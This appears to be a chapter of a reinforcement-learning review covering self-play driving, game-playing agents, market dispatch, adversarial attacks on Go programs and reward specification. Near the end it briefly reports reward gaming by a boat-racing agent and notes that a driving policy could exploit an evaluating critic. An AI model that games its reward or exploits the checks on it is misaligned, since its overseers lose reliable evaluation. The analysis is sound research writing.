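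The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of each time step. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999, so a reward one minute away keeps 82% of its value. DriveRL, a more recent driving system, takes steps of 0.2 seconds with a factor of 0.99, so the same reward keeps only 5%. Even mild discounting makes a policy favour earlier rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept every red light in training to at most 10 seconds, so that a driver with a high red-light penalty would never gain more reward by running one than by waiting. In tests, the policy also waited at much longer lights.

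In Gigaflow, route finding only provides an input to the policy. The simulator computes distances along the road network in advance with Dijkstra's algorithm, and the policy observes how far each nearby stretch of lane is from its next goal. The policy can still leave the shortest route. When the researchers put an obstruction 156 metres ahead, it took another road.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of self-play

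Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Each world has up to 150 road users. The roads come from eight synthetic maps, which the simulator stretches, skews and flips at random. A single policy, trained with PPO, controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Training uses no human driving data and no scripted traffic. A full training run takes less than ten days and covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. The computation costs under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total.

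Gigaflow varies how these copies behave so that the policy learns to deal with more than one kind of driver. In every episode, each road user receives new reward weights as an input to the policy. Some drivers become cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. Each driver receives only its own weights, so it has to be ready for any of these styles in the others. After training, an engineer can choose a style by setting the weights. The simulator also impairs some drivers: up to 5% occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. Training excludes the impaired drivers' own experience, so the policy learns to avoid them without learning to imitate them.

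Most driving is uneventful and teaches the policy little, so Gigaflow discards the steps whose estimated advantage is close to zero. These are about 80% of the total, and discarding them makes training 2.3 times faster. Some skills still take many billions of steps to learn. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the farthest lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion, all of them merged reliably.

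Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three benchmarks built by other groups. On Val14, a set of 1,118 short scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. The researchers blamed none of its 15 collisions there on the policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. On Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged that five of these collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. They were assessing a policy they had developed themselves, although they published videos of the incidents.

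The best-known result is that the policy drove for an average of 17.5 simulated years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. According to the paper, American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But the simulated test was easier than real traffic in several ways. Every vehicle ran the same policy with weights that put safety first, the researchers removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, and each driver perceived vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The figures also imply an average speed of only about 20 km/h. The result shows that cautious copies of one policy can share a simulated road for years between incidents, but the test didn't measure how often the policy would crash among people.

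### Real maps and roadworks

The simulator in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) adds roadworks, crash scenes and jaywalkers, which Gigaflow's worlds lack. It uses real road layouts from Waymo and nuPlan data, and also contains parked cars, traffic cones and vehicles that follow hand-written rules. As in Gigaflow, the policy learns by self-play with randomised reward weights and without human demonstrations. Training hides the destination from 30% of vehicles so that the policy learns to drive sensibly without one.

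The policy scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly more than Gigaflow. The larger gain came on InterPlan, a benchmark of 80 rare situations such as construction zones and accident sites, where TerraZero scored 70.87 and the best earlier planner scored 63.66. Wu and colleagues point out that these situations resemble scenes the policy had practised, so the score is better evidence that practice works than that the policy can handle unfamiliar situations. They also set the policy's reward inputs separately for each benchmark, although they didn't retrain it. On a larger version of InterPlan, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding collisions but only 67 for progress along the route, its lowest mark, so it was more likely to get stuck in unusual scenes than to crash.

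Unfamiliar roads seem to cause driving policies few problems. Wu and colleagues trained one policy only on nuPlan's maps and another on Waymo's, then compared how closely each reproduced human driving in Waymo's scenes. The scores for vehicles were almost equal, at 0.733 and 0.740.

*DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, which starts each training run from a recorded nuPlan scene. The policy controls one car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules. The reward multiplies six scores for safety, legality and comfort, so a zero on any one makes the whole reward zero. Training took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs. DriveRL scored 94.25 on Val14 with reacting traffic, and a short search at decision time raised this to 94.53. The search samples up to 64 alternative first actions, simulates each for five steps and adds the critic's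 estimate of later reward. It replaces the policy's choice only if an alternative scores better by a fixed margin, which guards against picking an action just because the critic overrates it.

### Driving from camera images

All these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which no camera supplies directly. Learning from images by trial and error takes a lot of computation, because the simulator has to draw every frame and a large network has to process it. *Pictura* (2026) reduces the computation needed for drawing by rendering only the outlines of lanes and vehicles from the driver's viewpoint.

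Xiaomi's team uses DriveRL as a teacher for DriveZero, a planner that sees only camera images, which avoids trial and error with images. For each recorded scene, the teacher receives the exact positions and produces a trajectory, and the student learns to match it using the camera images from the same moment. The student proposes 64 trajectories, and training adjusts only the one closest to the teacher's, so different proposals can specialise in different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to score the proposals, and the planner picks the highest-scoring one at test time.

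With extra simulated training data, DriveZero scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, while the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. DriveZero scored higher because it made faster progress, not because it drove more safely. It scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and 99.4 for staying on the road, while the humans had perfect marks for both. In a comparison with a smaller network, students of a teacher trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.6, slightly below the 93.9 scored by students of human drivers. The teacher's advantage was that it could also show how to drive to destinations the human hadn't chosen, and adding these examples raised the score to 94.4.

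A student trained only to copy recorded situations may not know how to recover when its own errors take it outside them. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses this with DAgger, a method in which the student drives in a simulator while a teacher supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. The resulting planner, Gigapixel, scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, a benchmark that reconstructs real scenes and changes the images as the car moves. DriveZero scored 39.4 with comparable data and 46.6 with the extra simulated data. All three scores are far below those on nuPlan, so driving from images in a scene that responds to the car is still much harder than driving from exact positions.

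The team has also tried DriveRL, the teacher, in a small fleet of real cars, where separate software supplies the positions of other vehicles, the map and the route. The team trained the policy for these cars by self-play, because rule-based traffic doesn't react as real drivers do. *DriveZero* reports a demonstration on a crowded city street, but not the distance driven or how often a human intervened.

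### What happens when the other drivers are different?

On Val14, most of the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that speeds a car up towards its preferred speed unless the gap ahead is too small. A planner can do well among such predictable drivers without being able to deal with other kinds. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, show that a planner can score above 92 just by following its lane and checking for collisions. They built a harder benchmark, BehaviorBench, from 1,000 busy scenes with several kinds of traffic. Eugene Vinitsky worked on both BehaviorBench and Gigaflow.

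A policy trained by self-play, with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road, scored 59 out of 100 among copies of itself. It scored 45 among IDM vehicles and 37 among recorded human traffic, where it also caused the most collisions. Recorded drivers can't react, so some of those collisions may have been unavoidable, but IDM vehicles do react and the score fell there too. Over 100 billion training steps, the rate of collisions the policy caused among its own copies stayed near zero, while the rate among IDM vehicles remained about ten times higher and showed no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, left an even larger gap.

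This doesn't refute the claim that Gigaflow is robust, because these training runs kept the reward weights fixed. Gigaflow varies the weights, which exposes the policy to many kinds of driver, and Distelzweig and colleagues call this an effective but resource-intensive remedy. They didn't test Gigaflow itself on BehaviorBench, so the evidence that it is robust to other drivers comes mainly from the original benchmarks. Gigaflow has also been difficult to reproduce. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which used the open-source simulator PufferDrive, did not reach its performance.

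Another remedy is to combine the policy with rules. Distelzweig and colleagues let PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, drive until all of its proposed trajectories score zero. The learned policy then suggests several actions, and the planner simulates each for one second before choosing. In busy scenes this raised the score from 45 to 57 among IDM vehicles and from 37 to 52 among recorded drivers, but it brought no gain in very cautious traffic. The gain on InterPlan was also small:

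| Planner | Val14 (reacting traffic) | InterPlan (80 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 42 |
| Self-play with a simple reward | 67.2 | 42 |
| Rules combined with self-play | 92.5 | 43 |
| Gigaflow | 93.8 | not reported |
| TerraZero | 94.2 | 71 |
| DriveRL | 94.3 | not reported |

The simple self-play policy scores low on Val14 largely because it gets poor marks for comfort (39) and for keeping a safe time to collision (63). The success of Gigaflow and TerraZero therefore depends on their detailed rewards and varied traffic as well as self-play.

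### How much does a little human data help?

Driving depends on shared conventions, unlike chess, where a player trained by self-play doesn't need to know its opponent's habits because a strong move is strong against anyone. Two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, but crash if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Self-play can settle on either convention, so a policy could learn to keep left, pass every test against copies of itself, and then crash into people who keep right. Gigaflow's rewards for staying in the correct lane prevent this mistake, but designers can't easily list every convention.

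Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, let recorded drivers supply the conventions. They first train a policy τ to imitate a small sample of human driving. They then freeze it and train the actual policy π by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training minimises

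L = L_PPO + λ E[Σ_a τ(a|o) log(τ(a|o)/π(a|o))]

Here L_PPO is the usual PPO loss, o is what the driver observes and λ sets the strength of the human influence. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows when π rarely takes actions that humans often take. Suppose the imitation policy gives way at a junction 90% of the time. The divergence is then 0.37 if π gives way half the time, and 1.76 if it does so only 10% of the time. The expectation covers the situations that π encounters, many of which never occur in the human sample.

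The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes among recorded traffic:

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human data | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with human data | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
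| Imitation with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut the collisions that the policy caused by two-thirds, and more than three hours brought no further reduction. However, departures from the road roughly doubled, so the overall gain in safety is smaller than the fall in collisions. The remaining collisions were also less severe. Those that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, which makes serious injury much more likely, fell from about 50 to about one. This is partly because the policy drove more slowly. Discounting rewards early arrival, and the policy finished a typical scene in 38 steps without human data but took 64 with it.

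In the 200 most difficult scenes, the policies that used human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. All these tests used simulated or recorded drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues do not settle how well the results apply to real roads.

An earlier method, SPACeR, uses the same kind of penalty but takes its human reference from a large model trained on Waymo's full set of about 500,000 scenes. On Waymo's measure of realism, SPACeR raised the score for vehicles from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741. Its training also replays recorded pedestrians and cyclists, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. TerraZero scored 0.740 for vehicles without any human driving data, so detailed rewards and varied traffic can apparently make simulated vehicles about as realistic. For pedestrians and cyclists, SPACeR scored 0.729 and TerraZero 0.688, which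 suggests that designers find it harder to specify how people walk and cycle than how they drive.

### Racing drones and drifting balloons

Reinforcement learning had an early success outside simulation in drone racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes Swift, a small quadcopter that flew through a course of gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The team trained its policy with PPO in a simulator, with rewards for approaching the next gate and keeping it in view. They then recorded a few real flights, measured how these differed from the simulator's predictions, added the differences to the simulator and continued training there.

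Swift did not take its opponent into account, and four of its ten losses followed a collision with the other drone. A policy that has to overtake and avoid rivals needs rivals to train against, and it can overfit to them, just as a driving policy can.

Reinforcement learning also works for much slower machines. Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access from the stratosphere. A balloon has no engine to move it sideways, but winds blow in different directions at different heights, so it can steer by rising or sinking. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare et al., 2020) describes a controller trained to decide every three minutes whether to rise, sink or stay at the same height. Its reward depends on staying within 50 km of a target. The balloon can measure the wind only where it is, so the controller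 also receives estimates for other heights and a measure of their uncertainty. In a 39-day experiment over the Pacific, it kept balloons near their target better than Loon's previous controller.

### What Waymo says about its own training

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its methods in general terms in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). It considers replayed recordings insufficient for training and testing because the traffic in them does not respond to what the car does. It therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react, and says this makes reinforcement learning possible. Other developers can use a similar approach with AlpaGym, an open-source training framework described in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

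Waymo has also built an automated critic, a separate AI system that looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Despite its name, it isn't the critic of an actor-critic algorithm. It checks for danger, traffic violations, rough braking and awkward turns. It reviews the millions of miles that the cars drive each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can focus on the hardest cases. Waymo says it keeps the critic separate because the driving system would otherwise be "grading its own homework". Another system, on board the car, checks each planned path before the car follows it.

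Waymo's description of its simulation and critic omits the reward function, the learning algorithm and the share of the car's behaviour that comes from reinforcement learning. It also omits how often the critic misses bad driving and whether the critic's assessments are used as rewards in training. If they are, the driving policy could learn to exploit the critic's mistakes, and the critic would no longer be an independent check.

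## How is reinforcement learning used to plan against and alongside other decision makers?

A driving policy that does well among copies of itself can crash more often among unfamiliar drivers. This difficulty arises wherever several parties act at once, because the result of one party's action depends on what the others do. If the others' policies are fixed, they are part of the environment, and the Bellman equations still apply. If the others are also learning, the transition probabilities change, and values estimated from earlier experience go out of date.

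There is also no longer a single best policy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock but loses to scissors. Game theory therefore uses two other concepts. A best response is a policy that maximises a player's expected return given the other players' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Randomness is needed here, even though an MDP always has an optimal policy without it, because a player who does not randomise is easy to beat.

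### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π,σ) be the first player's expected return when it plays π and its opponent plays σ, so that the opponent's return is −u(π,σ). Suppose π* and σ* form an equilibrium, and let v = u(π*,σ*). The opponent cannot gain by leaving σ*, so for every policy σ

u(π*,σ) ≥ v

The first player therefore earns at least v on average, whatever the opponent does. No policy can guarantee more, because if the opponent plays σ*, the first player cannot average more than v by switching from π* to another policy.

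A policy's exploitability is the amount by which a best-responding opponent can push its return below v. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25 per round. The equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero, but it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would win every round.

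The guarantee depends on a single opponent gaining whatever the first player loses, so it can fail with three players. Suppose each of three players picks A or B, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three pick A, they are in equilibrium, since anyone who switches alone pays 2. But if the second and third players both switch to B, the first player pays 2 despite still picking A. Against two opponents who coordinate secretly, the best the first player can guarantee is an average loss of 1, by picking A or B with equal probability.

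Games with mixed interests have no such guarantee, even with two players. For example, both drivers keeping left on a narrow road is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but following one gives a driver no protection against someone who follows the other.

### Why self-play can go in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains each new version of a policy to beat the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, a version that always plays rock leads to one that always plays paper, then to one that always plays scissors, and then back to rock. Each version always beats its predecessor, so these win rates would suggest steady progress, but the fourth version is the same as the first. Smaller updates don't fix this, because the policies then tend to circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

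One remedy is to train each version against the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, this average approaches the equilibrium even though the individual versions keep changing. With neural networks, however, an exact average requires storing every version, and an approximate one introduces errors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) changes the learning process so that the latest policy itself converges. Its algorithm, R-NaD, subtracts a penalty from a player's reward when the player's policy departs from a reference policy, and adds the opponent's penalty to keep the game zero-sum. Learning then settles at a fixed point, which R-NaD uses as the new reference when it repeats the process.

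They illustrated this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads. Learning first settles with the matching player showing heads 89.6% of the time and the other player 26.3%. Applying the same rule again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%.

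### Go, chess and hidden information

In chess and Go both players see the whole board, so they can aim for the move that leads to the best position without randomising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through "sheer computing power", according to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Lee's only win came after three defeats, and Fortune (2016) reported that DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, expected AlphaGo's loss to help the team find the program's weaknesses. AlphaZero, trained purely by self-play, won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish in 2017 and drew the rest. In a 1,000-game match published in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6.

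A 2026 match gives an idea of how far Go programs are ahead of people. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, won two of three games against KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a two-stone head start and extra time (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

Hidden information makes planning harder. In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a board and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. A move's value depends on what the opponent infers from it, and therefore on what the player would have done with different pieces. For example, if a player advanced only strong pieces, the opponent would know that any advancing piece was strong, so a good player sometimes advances a weak one.

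DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues trained with R-NaD, learned this kind of bluff without data from human games. In one match it chased an opponent's high-ranking piece with a weak Scout, as if the Scout were the top piece. The opponent brought up a Spy, the only piece that can capture the top piece by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people in April 2022, which placed it third in the all-time ranking of an online platform. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs.

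The ranking measures DeepNash's average results against people who mostly were not trying to find its flaws, although DeepMind (2022) presented it as a sign that the program is very hard to exploit. Perolat and colleagues note that training a best response to DeepNash would measure its exploitability, but that this is computationally intractable in a game of this size.

Training a program to play Stratego well has since become much cheaper. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained their program, Ataraxos, for a few thousand dollars, at about 1/500th of DeepNash's computing cost and with 1/30th as many games. Their training method penalises departures from random play, strongly at first and then less and less, while also shrinking the updates. This damps the cycles while allowing rapid early progress. Reducing the penalty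 too quickly made the policy too predictable, and often easy to exploit.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos also searches during play. A separate network, trained on self-play games, proposes likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out each candidate move under many of these guesses, estimates the move's value from the resulting positions, and adjusts its move probabilities for that decision only. It then picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities. A typical move took 1.26 seconds.

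Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. These conditions make the series a better test of exploitability than a ranking, though one expert cannot search for flaws as thoroughly as a program that plays millions of games.

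Simpler methods sometimes succeed too. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used plain policy-gradient self-play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information, with rewards based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, their program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so self-play does not always lead to cycling. The program performed best when it used a moving average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights.

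### Diplomacy and the need for human data

Diplomacy has seven players, who negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Most attacks need another player's support, but promises are not binding. The equilibrium guarantee doesn't apply, and a good policy has to fit the way people play. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used self-play and no human data to train a program on a version of the game without negotiation. It became superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it learned a style of play incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

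Cicero, a program built by Meta, therefore combines self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour, the same kind of penalty that later improved self-play driving. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, then chooses its own. A language model writes messages that match the planned moves, and filters remove nonsensical or strategically harmful messages.

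Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) reported that Meta's Cicero passed as human in 40 games of Diplomacy with 82 players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, where an equal share would be 14.3%, and that it ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game. Meta's researchers said they could keep its messages "largely honest and helpful". But Cicero replans every turn, so a message that matched its plan when sent can still mislead the recipient if the plan changes.

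Cicero's success seems to owe more to tactics than to diplomacy. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but its communication was limited, and it struggled to persuade and deceive.

### Matching drivers and passengers

Companies also use reinforcement learning to plan in markets, where they control only some of the decisions. A ride-hailing company must repeatedly match passengers with drivers, and each trip moves a driver, which affects later trips. *Large-Scale Order Dispatch in On-Demand Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach used at DiDi, the Chinese company. The system learns a driver's expected future earnings at each place and time. It scores each possible match by the fare plus the change in the driver's expected future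 earnings, then chooses the combination of matches with the highest total score.

Suppose a driver can expect to earn $85 over the rest of a shift from their current location. A $12 trip to a suburb, where the driver could expect to earn a further $80, scores 12 + 80 − 85 = 7. A $9 trip to the centre, where the driver could expect to earn a further $90, scores 9 + 90 − 85 = 14, so the trip with the lower fare is the better match.

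The American company Lyft tested its new algorithm for matching drivers with passengers by using switchback tests, in which a whole city alternates between the new algorithm and the old one over successive periods. Randomly splitting passengers between the two algorithms would work less well, because both groups would compete for the same drivers and a gain for one group might simply be a loss for the other. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports weeks of switchback tests in most of Lyft's markets. Lyft estimated that the new algorithm, which updates its estimates of drivers' earnings in real time, allowed drivers to serve millions more passengers a year and increased annual revenue by more than $30 million.

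The figure is Lyft's own estimate. A switchback test can also miss slow effects, such as drivers changing their working hours or a competitor changing its prices. The algorithm treats drivers, passengers and competitors as part of the environment. This is reasonable as long as their behaviour stays roughly the same. Nobody in this market is searching for the inputs on which the algorithm does worst, the way an opponent in a game might.

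### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, ran such a search against KataGo. They trained an adversary on games against a frozen copy of the program, and it learned only from its own moves. The adversary used the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but predicted its opponent's replies by querying KataGo's network, which required access to the network's outputs but not its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and then against ones that also searched more.

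The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely, so the researchers trained a second adversary against the protected version.

The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected program playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program running 4,096 simulations per move, a superhuman setting. Even with ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Its network typically estimated a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the end,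 often until one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which is superhuman and beats human amateurs, but those amateurs easily beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors.

Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. The strategy worked much better when people used it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones. A human professional would almost never lose with that advantage. Other players have since used ring attacks against several leading programs.

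### Three defences and their failure

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The program soon learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would withstand adversaries trained against them.

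Their second defence was a simulated arms race. Over nine rounds, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the latest KataGo. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained this program entirely by self-play, in case the old architecture was the reason for the weakness. All three defences failed:

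| Defence | Type of new attack | Simulations per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
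| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computation as the program it attacked, but it almost never won once that program searched more deeply. Yet most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring with slightly different shapes. People find all of them about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea. In the first attack in the table, the adversary exploits the rule against repeating a position. KataGo gives up two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back, which the rule forbids.

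In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), *ResTNet*, got better results with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. From 24 starting positions containing rings, the existing adversary won 24% of games against it, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, which is the test the other defences failed. KataGo has also released stronger networks, most recently in March and April 2026, but the earlier networks' vulnerability didn't come from a lack of strength.

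Another proposal is to train against a varied population of opponents, as some programs for complex video games do. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in the fighting game Street Fighter, a policy trained in the single-player game was easier to exploit than almost all policies trained by two-player methods, which included training against populations. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every policy more than half the time. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of this gap is uncertain because the result came from a single training run per agent.

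### Why high average strength was not enough

A win rate is an average over particular opponents, while exploitability depends on how a program does against the opponent best able to beat it. Self-play improves the average directly, but it improves the worst case only if training reaches the relevant situations. Suppose a program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the mistake would raise its win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so the training signal to correct it is very weak. But an opponent who knows about the mistake can try to reach that kind of position in every game.

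Copies of the same program also share blind spots. If neither copy recognises that a ring of stones is in danger, neither attacks it, and their games contain few examples to learn from. Self-play is guaranteed to produce an unexploitable policy only if it reaches an equilibrium, and nobody can check this in a game as large as Go.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the transformer was vulnerable too. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional network that lost 70% of its games in the *ResTNet* experiment had learned only from a million games between human amateurs. Perhaps any training data in which large rings are rare produces the same weakness.

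Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in vehicles or automated trading could have dire consequences. The comparison with vehicles is limited because the adversary gained whatever its victim lost, while most drivers want to avoid a crash too. The adversary also needed thousands of GPU-days of practice against an unchanging copy of its victim. An attacker would find it harder to practise against a real car, and the manufacturer could change the software after the first incident. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

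Physical systems are harder to protect in other ways. A Go adversary can only place a stone or pass, whereas someone attacking a car might also interfere with its sensors or block its path. In small card games and other settings, *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied a related attack in which an adversary removes some of a player's options. Targeted removal did more damage than random removal, and the victims didn't recover with further training.

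Rare situations can also arise without an attacker. A situation that occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving would be very hard to find in ordinary testing, but a fleet that drives a million hours a month would encounter it about ten times a month.

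## When does maximising a reward fail to deliver what the designer wanted?

A policy can fail to do what its designer wanted because no reward function expresses the goal, because the designer wrote the wrong one, or because training failed to maximise it. The Go programs had the third problem. Their reward, winning the game, was uncontroversial, but training had not found the best policy for it. Outside games, it is often unclear whether the reward is right. The reward can also be wrong in a game. In one boat-racing video game, an agent earned points for collecting power-ups, so it circled to collect them instead of following the course.

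### What can a reward express?

According to the reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, everything people mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

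Four of these come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of choice under risk:

- **Completeness:** any two lotteries are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
- **Transitivity:** preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

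Together they guarantee that every history has a utility u, and the reward for a step could then be the change in utility it brings. But that change may depend on everything that happened before, whereas an MDP needs a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories A and B multiplies the difference between their utilities by a fixed factor:

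u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1, is the discount for that step and may vary from step to step. A shared beginning can weaken or erase a preference but can't reverse it.

Some reasonable goals break an axiom. A person who considers two values incomparable violates completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no reward function can encode such a goal. Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants the fewest steps, provided that the chance of a fall is at most 5%. The short route has a 10% risk and the long one has none, so the owner prefers the long one. Independence then requires the owner to prefer the long route to a coin toss between the two. But the coin toss carries a risk of exactly 5% and takes two steps on average instead of three, so the owner prefers the coin toss. No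 single reward produces both preferences. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, which set separate limits on expected costs.

### A task that no Markov reward captures

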